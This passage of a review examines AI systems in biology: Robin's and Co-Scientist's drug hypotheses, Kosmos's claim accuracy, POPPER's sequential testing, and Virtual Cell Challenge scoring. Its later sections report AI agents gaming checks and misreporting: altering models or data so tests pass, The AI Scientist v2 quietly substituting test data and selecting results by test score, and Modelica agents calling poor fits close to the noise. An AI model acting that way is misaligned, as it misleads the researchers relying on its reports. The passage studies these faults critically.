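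That effect was much stronger in some cell types than in others. The table gives the concentration of KIRA6 that halved each cell type's survival, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell type.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, not this leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

The drug harmed the comparison cells at a lower concentration than it took to harm two of the four leukaemia lines. Gottweis and colleagues instead emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the comparison cells.

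The experiment also provides little evidence about the mechanism. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, and the hypothesis is that leukaemia cells depend on this protein. If the drug kills the cells, the hypothesis could be right, but the drug could also be killing them in some other way. A laboratory could try to refute the hypothesis by disabling the gene for IRE1α. If the cells live without the protein, they don't depend on it. If KIRA6 still kills them, it must also act on something else.

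Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in this work and in a second paper, published the same day, as largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. The second paper is about Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse.

Robin's first subject was dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system proposed helping a layer of cells in the retina swallow and digest debris, then suggested 30 existing drugs that might do this. The researchers tested five of the highest-ranked suggestions. After Robin received the results and proposed more drugs, they tested another ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

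Robin's data-analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing by a factor of 7.5, whereas a human analysis of the same experiment gave a factor of 1.75. Ghareeb and colleagues note that scientists differ in which cells they count in such data, and that this choice can affect the conclusion. A second analysis is therefore useful when an AI system both proposes a drug and analyses the test.

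The researchers also changed the assay. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they were available. The beads glow once they reach the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. A drug might help cells swallow beads but not real debris, or it might brighten the beads by making the compartment more acidic without making the cells swallow more.

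At Robin's suggestion, the team then looked for a mechanism by measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, a related drug from the first round. The activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. Ghareeb and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether such changes are specific to this drug or would follow any large increase in swallowing. Blocking the pump and adding the drug again would help to show whether *ABCA1* is part of the mechanism or only a consequence of the increased swallowing.

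*A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds a second effective drug, KL001, which is one of the stronger cases from 2026. A published study had already shown that Y-27632, the drug from the first round, improved swallowing by retinal cells, so that success partly repeated the literature. KL001 acts on the cell's daily clock, and to FutureHouse's knowledge nobody had proposed this way of increasing swallowing. In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues also mention tests in cells taken from human retinas. Neither drug can count as a treatment for the disease without animal tests and clinical trials.

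### Kosmos and its interpretations

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in existing data. It can run for up to 12 hours, and in an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to check each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The published percentages imply these counts:

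| Basis of the statement | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Proposed mechanisms are mostly interpretations, so the third row matters more here than the overall figure. That row covers only 19 statements, so the true share of correct ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Each Kosmos description of a discovery contains about 25 claims. If 79.4% are right, about five are wrong.

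Kosmos can analyse data well and still propose a doubtful mechanism. In one case, it concluded from genetic data that high blood levels of the protein SOD2 probably reduce scarring of the heart. Human researchers analysed the same data, and 31 of the 32 proteins they identified were also on Kosmos's list. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant changes the amount of SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small regulatory RNA binds. Databases of predicted binding sites list none at that position. Mitchener and colleagues concede that the variant may not work this way, though other forms of regulation remain possible.

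In another case, Kosmos studied the brains of cooled mice and concluded that their cells were recycling the building blocks of RNA rather than making new ones. This was a conclusion about rates, but the data contained only amounts, and many combinations of rates could give the same amounts. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't settle the question.

They checked Kosmos's discoveries mostly against human analyses and other datasets. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 mechanism were still under way when they published.

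In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared the genes Kosmos had chosen with genes picked at random, and classed one hypothesis as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false.

The false claim was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53. The correlation was −0.40, in the wrong direction, and 75.6% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. The test didn't support the claim, but with only four cell lines it could hardly refute it either. Two unrelated rankings of four items agree perfectly or are exactly reversed one time in 12, so even a perfect correlation would have been weak evidence.

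The evidence for the well-supported hypothesis is also weaker than it looks. The activity of the gene *CDO1* before radiation predicted how strongly a group of other genes switched on afterwards, with a correlation of 0.70. Only 0.39% of random genes predicted this as well as *CDO1* did, but in a genome of 20,000 genes that is about 78 genes. If Kosmos had searched the whole genome for a strong correlation, it would have been bound to find one like this. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos and acknowledge that new data would be a better test.

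### How to count repeated tests

An AI agent can also run many tests of one hypothesis and stop at the first one that supports it. Suppose a gene has no effect on a disease, and the agent runs up to five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false positive. The chance that it gets a false positive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that controls this risk. One agent designs a test, another carries it out, and the system combines the results. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories, but it tries to refute the null hypothesis that the proposed effect does not exist. If it succeeds, it counts the biologist's hypothesis as validated, and otherwise as unvalidated rather than refuted.

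Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect:

e = κ p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½, this becomes e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, and a p-value of 0.0001 gives 50. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false positive. For a risk of 10%, the product must reach 10.

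The rule works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one pound and stakes everything on each test. If there is no effect, the odds are fair or worse, so the gambler ends with at most one pound on average. The chance of ending with ten pounds or more then can't exceed 10%, because otherwise the average would be above one pound. This holds even if the gambler decides after each bet whether to continue.

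Huang and colleagues give an example in which POPPER tests whether the gene *ZAP70* regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The e-values below use κ = ½, which reproduces the published products:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does *ZAP70* activity vary with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
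| Do variants that alter *ZAP70* activity also alter the pathway's activity? | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Are rare *ZAP70* variants associated with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product exceeds 10, so POPPER rejects the null hypothesis.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must be true as well.
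2. Each e-value must average at most 1 given the earlier results. The design agent therefore sees only descriptions of a dataset before choosing a test, not the data. The agents' training must also be independent of the data.
3. The decision to stop may depend only on results obtained so far.

The second test in the example may violate the first assumption. *ZAP70* and interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, a kind of immune cell. Tissues with more T cells tend to have more of both, even if neither affects the other. Without the second test, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 23.1, or about 5.8, and POPPER does not reject the null hypothesis. The second assumption is also doubtful when a language model has learned from papers that analyse the same public datasets.

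POPPER has a separate agent that discards irrelevant tests. To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that the proposed relationships disappeared. With the false-positive limit set at 10%, POPPER wrongly validated 8% to 10% of the hypotheses in three collections. Without the relevance check, the rate was 13% to 34%. But shuffling probably also removes correlations that arise because two genes are active in the same cells, so these rates may not reflect the problem with the *ZAP70* test. In real data, POPPER validated 58% to 64% of the hypotheses the researchers considered true. The language models tested date from 2024, and newer ones might choose better tests.

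A false-positive rate of 10% is also high for a system that generates many hypotheses. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 mechanisms and 100 are right. If POPPER validates 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 60 right mechanisms and 90 wrong ones. Requiring a product of 100 would pass at most about nine wrong ones on average, but it would also miss more of the right ones.

### What a failed prediction refutes

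A prediction about a cell always depends on both the proposed mechanism and assumptions about the assay, the growth medium, the strain and the rest of the model. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but it may not be the mechanism. The mutants that lived on leaked vitamins seemed to refute correct predictions because the researchers had simulated the wrong growth medium.

A failed prediction counts less against a mechanism when the assay is less reliable. Suppose a biologist thinks a mechanism is 70% likely to be right. It predicts that a certain mutant will die, but the mutant appears to grow. Assume for simplicity that the mutant always appears to grow if the mechanism is wrong or the assay is faulty. If the assay is faulty 10% of the time, the probability that the mechanism is right drops from 70% to 19%. If it is faulty 40% of the time, the probability drops only to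 48%.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the assay separately. A mutant that is certain to die shows whether the assay can detect death, and a second assay of a different kind is unlikely to have the same fault. Without such tests, someone could defend a favourite mechanism forever by blaming the experiment, and an AI system could do this very easily because it can produce a plausible excuse for every failure. A biologist should ask for an explanation that a new measurement can check, such as the wrong speed for Tdk.

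A successful prediction can also mislead, because a rival mechanism may predict the same thing. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons in one part of the brain lose the enzymes that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. The fat then appears on the outside and signals immune cells to eat the neuron. A second mouse dataset showed the same fall in the activity of the genes for these enzymes and the same rise in the activity of genes that immune cells use for eating. But gene activity could also change because the neurons are already dying of something else. Raising the enzymes' levels in old mice would help distinguish the two explanations, because the neurons should survive longer if Kosmos is right. The previous section described how a program can search for such experiments.

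### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Co-Scientist's cancer work covered 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 possible pairs. The researchers tested eight single drugs in the laboratory, all against one type of cancer. Gottweis and colleagues say that testing such hypotheses on a large scale is infeasible because the experiments take too much time and money.

We can infer little about untested hypotheses from the success rate among tested ones. Three of the first five leukaemia drugs worked, but specialists had picked those five from a list that the system had already ranked. Ranking may also favour ideas that resemble published work, which would make surprising mechanisms less likely to be tested. Researchers often don't publish failed experiments, so an AI system can propose a mechanism that a laboratory has already refuted. Gottweis and colleagues list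 Co-Scientist's lack of access to negative results as a limitation.

Even sorting the hypotheses takes scarce expertise. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether one of Kosmos's claims is accurate, new and important. A half-day Kosmos run produces a report with three or four discoveries, and an expert checking all of it would have to assess 75 to 100 claims.

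Fewer experiments are needed if each one can refute many hypotheses. Thousands of barcoded mutants can grow in one flask, so a single experiment can test every prediction a model makes about their growth on one food. If 20 AI-written models of embryo implantation all require the same adhesion protein, blocking that protein could refute all 20. Measuring enzyme speeds is much slower, because a biochemist has to make and purify each protein and find an assay that works for it. The *M. genitalium* team could test only three of its ten proposals, even though no AI system was adding more.

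## Blind prediction contests and the choice of score

One set of laboratory measurements can test hundreds of models, provided none of the modellers has seen it. In a blind prediction contest, the organisers make new measurements and keep them secret. They tell entrants what they did to the cells, the entrants submit predictions, and a program scores each entry, so nobody has to read the models. Entrants also can't see the answers while improving a model, which is always a risk when modellers hold the withheld data themselves.

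The best-known example is CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and entrants predict each shape from the protein's sequence. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as an experiment would. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, now runs the Virtual Cell Challenge. According to LaPierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the aim was a contest like CASP that would eventually bring a similar breakthrough for cells.

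Biologists want to know a protein's shape, and they broadly agree on how to measure the distance between two shapes. They agree much less on how to score a prediction about the activity of 18,000 genes.

### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

For the first contest, Arc's laboratory silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, one gene per cell. It used CRISPR interference, which lowers a gene's activity without removing the gene. It then measured the activity of every gene in each of about 300,000 cells, about 1,000 for each silenced gene. Entrants could train on the results for some of the silenced genes. Arc used the results for others to score a public leaderboard and the rest to choose the winners. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and over 300 made a final entry.

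Most entries were learned cell models or simpler statistical ones. Arc has its own learned model, State. According to Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, Arc trained State on 167 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million cells altered by a drug, a genetic change or an immune signal. GenBio AI's AIDO.Cell is another large model of this general type.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores. The differential expression score measures whether an entry names the right genes. If T is the set of genes whose activity really changed and P is the set that the entry predicts, then

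score = (number of genes in both T and P) / (number of genes in T),

as *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) gives it. An entry could get full marks by listing every gene, so the contest counted only its strongest predictions, up to the number of genes in T.

The second score, perturbation discrimination, measures whether the prediction for one silenced gene is closer to the real result for that gene than to the results for the other silenced genes. The third is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and measured activity over all genes.

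Entrants soon found that they could raise the discrimination score by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose silencing gene A changes the activity of two other genes by +2 and −2, while silencing gene B changes them by +0.5 and 0. A model predicts changes of only +0.2 and −0.2 for A. If distance is the sum of the two errors, this prediction is 3.6 from the real result for A but only 0.5 from the result for B, so it counts as a failure. If the modeller multiplies the prediction by 20, to +4 and −4, the distances become 4 and 7.5, and it counts as a success even though the average error per gene has risen from 1.8 to 2.

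The mean absolute error should have discouraged such exaggeration, but teams could ignore it. Almost every entry did worse on it than a baseline that predicts the average cell, and the rules gave no further penalty for doing much worse. The second-place team noticed that discrimination carried about twice the weight of differential expression and designed its model accordingly. The third-place team rescaled its predictions to improve their discrimination score.

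Arc thought it unfair to change the rules midway, so it added a separate prize for the best average rank across seven scores, which Altos Labs won. The main prize went to BioMap Research, whose model combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team reported that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores. A regression method first described in 1970 led the contest for a while but finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

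### Simple baselines against deep learning

The contest's baselines were hard to beat, as were those in an earlier comparison of published models. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models, which had first been trained on large general collections of cells.

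The first test used cancer cells in which a laboratory had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The "additive" baseline adds the two single effects. If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by 2 and raising gene B increases it by 1, the baseline predicts an increase of 3 for the pair. All the deep learning models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

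Biologists are most interested in the cases where two genes together have a surprising effect, and adding up the genes' single effects can't predict these. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and an affected gene. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline can identify some of them because it differs most from the sum when the single effects are large, which is where many of the surprises occur. Several models' predictions also varied little. For most genes, three of the models predicted the same activity regardless of which genes' activity the laboratory had raised.

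In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of silencing a gene that was missing from their training data. None consistently beat the average of the training results or a simple linear model. The most accurate method was a linear model that also used results from silencing genes in a different type of cell.

The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, a type of cell that one model's developers had deliberately left out of its training. But the researchers asked the models' developers to review the code for the comparison, so careless use of the models probably doesn't explain the results.

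### How predicting no change can win

Some researchers blamed the scores instead. Silencing a gene usually has a clear effect on only a small share of other genes, so a score averaged over all genes mostly measures a model's predictions for the unaffected ones.

Suppose a cell has 10,000 genes and silencing one of them doubles the activity of 50 others. On a scale where 1 means a doubling, the right answer is 1 for those 50 genes and 0 for the other 9,950. The table compares three predictions by their mean squared error, where lower is better.

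| Prediction | Error over all 10,000 genes | Error over the 50 affected genes |
|---|---|---|
| No gene changes | 0.005 | 1 |
| Off by 0.1 for every gene | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every gene doubles | 0.995 | 0 |

The second model finds all 50 affected genes and gets the size of each effect nearly right. The first model finds none of them, yet its error over all genes is half as large, because the second model's small errors on the 9,950 unaffected genes add up. Similarly, a model that predicts growth for every mutant scores well when most mutants grow.

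The last column fixes this, but a model that predicts a doubling everywhere now gets the best score, because the test contains no negative examples. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, list this as the drawback of scoring only the most affected genes.

Averages can also score well because cells with a silenced gene may share some changes whichever gene it is, perhaps from the stress of the treatment. Suppose four genes change by 3, −3, 1 and −1, and the first two change this way in every treated cell. Predicting only the shared part (3, −3, 0, 0) gives a correlation of 0.95 with the real result, though it contains no information about which gene was silenced. *Systema*, a framework for avoiding this problem, found that simple averages did about as well as three established models on data from ten experiments. Subtracting the average response before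 calculating the correlation removes the advantage, but Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze point out that it is then unclear what a good baseline would be.

### The reply to Ahlmann-Eltze

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argues that such quirks of scoring explain why predicting the average so often beats deep learning. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues) proposes a way to test the scores themselves. It compares an uninformative prediction, such as the average, with a positive control that should be nearly as good as a prediction can get. The positive control is essentially a second sample of cells that received the same treatment, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. A score is well calibrated if it clearly separates the uninformative prediction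 from the positive control.

The error over all genes in the table could easily fail this test. If a repeat of the experiment were off by 0.1 for each gene, it would score worse than the prediction that nothing changes. A score that puts those two in the wrong order can't rank the models that fall between them.

Miller and colleagues examined 13 scores on 14 datasets. Mean squared error and correlation with changes measured relative to untreated cells were often poorly calibrated. Scores that rank predictions, or that give more weight to strongly affected genes, did better. On those scores, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline.

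This is a good objection to the claim that the models learned nothing. It doesn't refute the original result, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the pairs on only the most affected genes, and the additive baseline still won. Weighting by the size of the real effect also penalizes false alarms only lightly, so a researcher who must test every predicted gene in the laboratory might reasonably prefer a different score. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze would prefer that models predict things people care about directly, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

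The ranking of models can depend on even smaller choices, such as how many of the top predicted genes are counted. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets and varied that number. When they scored precision, raising the number of genes from 50 to the maximum changed the top-ranked method in 86.7% of cases. They found that part of the problem is that many models predict one average cell, but the scoring software requires many cells, so it is given copies of the same prediction.

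Suppose a gene's predicted activity is higher than its activity in 60 of 100 untreated cells. If the prediction is treated as a single cell, the difference is unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.73. Copying the prediction 100 times makes it look like 100 cells in perfect agreement, and the same test then gives a p-value of about 0.009. When Panagopoulos and colleagues tested predictions copied this way, 67.1% of all the predicted effects counted as statistically significant. BioMap's winning entry in 2025 also repeated its output to meet the requirements of the differential expression score. That score is less vulnerable to copying than precision is, because it limits how many predictions count.

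To limit the effect of the copies, Panagopoulos and colleagues counted at most the top few hundred genes. The best method overall was then a random forest, a standard statistical technique, using a public catalogue of gene functions. A random forest using features from a foundation model came second, so learned representations of genes may be useful even where the full neural network adds little.

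### The 2026 contest

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task. The laboratory silenced genes in six types of cell grown from different tissues. Entrants received measurements of the untreated cells and a list of the silenced genes, but no example of how those cells respond. The organisers used three cell types for the public leaderboard and kept the other three for the final test. They released the inputs for the final test two weeks before the deadline. The final ranking combined six scores to make it harder to exploit any single one.

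Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. Only 0.0198 separated second place from seventh. Changing how a model turns an average prediction into simulated single cells could shift the score by 0.004, so the order of those six teams means little, but Illumina's lead is too large to explain that way.

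The leading teams took much the same approach, looking up what happened when other laboratories silenced the same gene in other cells and then adjusting the result to the new cell type. They could do this because public data from one well-studied cancer cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes in the final test, and data from two other lines covered 298. The contest therefore tested prediction in a new cell type, but hardly tested whether teams could predict the effects of silencing a gene without such data. Illumina had a private atlas of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. FlowState had no laboratory and spent much of its effort making 222 public datasets comparable. Xaira had a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, but it used existing experiments to correct the model's output before submitting it.

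According to DeepTech, Arc's analysis of the leading models found that their predictions differ too little between cell types. When the same gene was silenced in different cell types, the similarity between the responses was 0.55 in the laboratory and 0.77 to 0.89 in the models' predictions. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models do not yet add much to what a researcher could learn from a measurement in another cell line.

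They also predicted too many effects. On the leaderboard data, silencing a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others significantly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. Simulated cells that vary too little might cause some of this excess, as with the copies. A contest with a single winning score would have hidden both faults. Finding them required knowledge of how real cells respond, but not of how Illumina's model works.

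### Where the dispute stands

The strongest recent evidence for deep learning comes from outside the contest. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind language model that learned from 564 million cells. Its developers trained it to predict how each response differs from the average response, so repeating the average would not improve its training score. Across 32 tests on withheld data, the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal, where 100% is roughly what repeating the experiment would achieve. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

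So a large neural network can now clearly beat the average on a sensible score, which answers the broadest form of the criticism. The same results support what Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues said about the models that existed when they wrote, since even the best of the earlier broad models did slightly worse than an average. But Wang and colleagues chose their own tests and score, and nobody has yet tested CellGemma in a blind contest.

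Researchers used the model to screen 15,000 compounds by simulation for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. In the laboratory, some of the selected compounds increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. A drug developer would probably find these results more persuasive than any correlation.

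AI agents can also design learned cell models. In *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents produced models competitive with the best hand-made ones on six datasets. A badly chosen score matters more when an agent can test thousands of designs against it.

### Entering a mechanistic model

A mechanistic model could enter a blind contest on the same terms as a neural network, because the program scores only the submitted numbers. If a model with thousands of named reactions predicts a cell's response less accurately than the average response of other cells does, those reactions are not yet helping with that task, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

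A good result would be much weaker evidence about the reactions. If a contest measured the drug-slowed enzyme described earlier only with little substrate, where the two possible mechanisms give nearly the same rate, a model with the wrong mechanism could win. The same model would lose badly if the enzyme were measured with plenty of substrate. Organisers can therefore test mechanisms to some extent by choosing conditions where rival explanations predict different results, but they have to know which explanations are in dispute.

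The score also covers only what the laboratory measured, which in the Virtual Cell Challenge is RNA after one gene is silenced. An entry could do well while being wrong about how long proteins last, as the *E. coli* whole-cell model was, if the error hardly affects RNA. Success in these cells also would not justify trusting the model about cells with two silenced genes, or about a cell inside a patient. Even in CASP, predicting a protein's shape accurately does not explain how the protein folds into it.

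A contest can directly test the causes a model states only if the organisers know the true ones, which in practice means using a simulated cell. In 2013, the DREAM8 contest gave entrants the structure of the *Mycoplasma genitalium* whole-cell model and simulated measurements, and asked them to work out hidden parameter values. This tested the entrants' methods for finding parameters, but not whether the model resembles the bacterium.

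A laboratory could run a blind contest for metabolic models of real cells, using barcoded mutants. It would grow the mutants on new foods, keep the results secret and ask every modeller to predict which ones grow. A language model could not have memorised the answers, whereas possible memorisation is the main weakness of the existing *E. coli* tests. The laboratory would need new measurements for every round, because published results can be used for training. Arc, for example, has released the whole 2025 dataset, including the results for the test genes, so anyone can now train on it.

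## AI reviewers and models built to pass their tests

Teams in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge exaggerated their predictions because they knew how the scoring worked. An AI agent that writes a cell model can exploit a check in the same way if it can see or guess the check.

Passing a test is evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 models, of which 100 are right. All the right ones pass a test, and 5% of the wrong ones pass by luck. Then 145 models pass, and 69% of those are right. But suppose the agent can run the test itself and revises every failing model until it passes, without correcting the mechanism. Then all 1,000 models pass, and only 10% are right. This can happen without any intent to cheat if the agent stops revising each model once it passes.

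### How a wrong model can pass

The most familiar way to make a model pass its tests is to tune its parameters. Two repairs to the four-reaction cell did this, and both gave it the right oxygen ratio, but the share of its sugar that it burned differed greatly between them.

An agent can also add reactions or genes. Gap-filling does this openly, but it can happen less visibly in the gene rules. Suppose the visible tests include 100 mutants that grow in the laboratory but die in the model. The agent could invent an isoenzyme for each one, so that another gene takes over from the missing gene. All 100 predictions would then be correct. The model would still pass every conservation check because its reactions would be unchanged, but it would be no better at predicting mutants outside those tests.

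A model can also pass a test because the outcome was written into it. A tissue model could include a rule that cells turn invasive on day 8, or place cells at the start where they are supposed to end up, which the prompt in Morpheus.AI forbids. People also build models this way. Chandratre and colleagues describe published simulations that could form a rosette pattern only if they started from a faint rosette. The agent's version formed one from random noise. A program can look for hard-coded outcomes by changing the starting state or removing the supposed cause, then checking whether the outcome changes.

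Finally, an agent can build many models and report only the best. Suppose half of 100 mutants grow, and 20 models guess at random whether each one does. Each model will be right about 50% of the time, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. A reader who sees only that score might think the model can predict growth.

### An audit of AI systems that do research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such problems in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. They invented a task that the language models could not have seen in training, which was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

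To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers while developing a method, the researchers made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100%. It got these scores by testing its method on part of the data or on new data it had made up, not by looking at the answers. The finished paper sometimes didn't mention the change in data.

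The researchers also gave both systems two equally good measures of accuracy, and added errors to the test data that made results look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently picked the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the measures. In all 20 runs where one particular measure came first, it reported only that one, even when the other would have looked better.

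The clearest fault was that both systems used test scores to choose which project to report, which makes the reported score too high, as with the 20 guessing models. The researchers gave each system five finished projects and recorded which one it would report. When the same project was best on all the data, The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82% of the time and never chose the worst. When the researchers reversed the test scores but not the development scores, it chose the project with the worst development scores 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time, up from 1%.

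Chandratre and colleagues cite this audit as evidence of data leakage, metric misuse and selection after the fact. The 2025 version supports the last claim, but it found no use of test answers in training and no deliberate misuse of metrics. The two systems are from 2025 and did machine-learning research, so the percentages may not apply to current agents that model cells.

### Agents as suppliers of physical models

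In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) tested agents on a similar task with machines instead of cells. Each agent received a description of a device, measurements and the size of the measurement noise. It had to build a mechanistic model in Modelica, a language for building models from standard parts such as springs, masses and resistors. Four of the devices were simulations with a known answer, and the fifth was a real switching magnet.

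The researchers treated the agent like an engineering firm delivering a model to a client, and checked each model it delivered in several ways. The table shows results on the four simulated devices for the nine language models that succeeded at least once, and omits seven others that never did.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the file run, using only permitted parts? | 133 of 138 runs |
| Is the error at most √2 times the noise? | 85 of those 133 |
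| Does the model also predict experiments the agent never saw? | 77 of those 85 |
| In models with a motor, does mechanical power out equal electrical power in? | 67 of 68 |

The factor √2 allows the model's own error to be as large as the noise. If the noise σ and the model's own error b are unrelated, the total error is √(σ² + b²), which equals √2 σ when b = σ.

The one model that failed the power check had passed every other check. It described a battery-powered motor, and its torque constant was within 1% of the true value. Over 20 seconds, the simulated motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

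The standard part for a motor has a single constant, k, which determines both how much torque a current produces and how much voltage the spinning motor generates against the battery. The agent instead built the motor from simpler parts, with one constant for the torque, k_t, and another for the voltage, k_e, and fitted them separately. The current i then follows

L di/dt = U − R i − k_e ω,

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and ω the motor's speed. Multiplying L, U, R and k_e by the same number leaves the current unchanged. The torque, k_t i, is unchanged too, so the motor turns at the same speed. The agent had measurements of current and speed only, and no amount of such data could have fixed that number. It arrived at a k_t of 1.158 and a k_e of 0.614, which makes the energy output 1.89 times the input.

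This fault resembles the energy-generating cycles in metabolic models, and a program can detect both without knowing the true mechanism. But other differences between the motor models broke no physical law. The accepted models included at least thirteen arrangements of parts and two kinds of friction. Both kinds of friction fit within the agreed accuracy because the motor's speed hardly varied after it started.

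The person who built the magnet also read seven of the models of it. Two behaved so similarly that he could not rank them. He would have adapted one of these to a new design because its parts followed the magnet's real dimensions. The other used fitted lengths and areas that matched none of those dimensions, so it would have needed refitting for a new design.

### Why a visible threshold helped

Most failures in the Modelica study (40 of 53) came from agents delivering models that visibly disagreed with the data used to fit them, not from exploiting a test. The agents knew the noise level, so they could have found the problem by dividing the model's error by the noise. In 23 of the 40 runs, the agent mentioned the excess error or a limitation of the model in its report. In 11, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, and in one of these it reported an error of 0.858 amperes when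 the noise was 0.5.

Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of language model and device that had often failed, but told the agents the √2 threshold. Thirteen of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. In 23 of the 24 runs, the agent compared its errors with the threshold. The other run ended without a report. No agent described a model with an error above the threshold as close to the noise.

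Agents do better when they know how accurate a model must be, so hiding everything about a check seems unwise. But they can exploit that knowledge more easily if they also have the data for the final test. Frochte and Schmidt cite a study in which coding agents that could query the tests delivered software with the tested behaviour and little else. A laboratory could tell an agent the required accuracy but withhold the mutants it will use to measure that accuracy.

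### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

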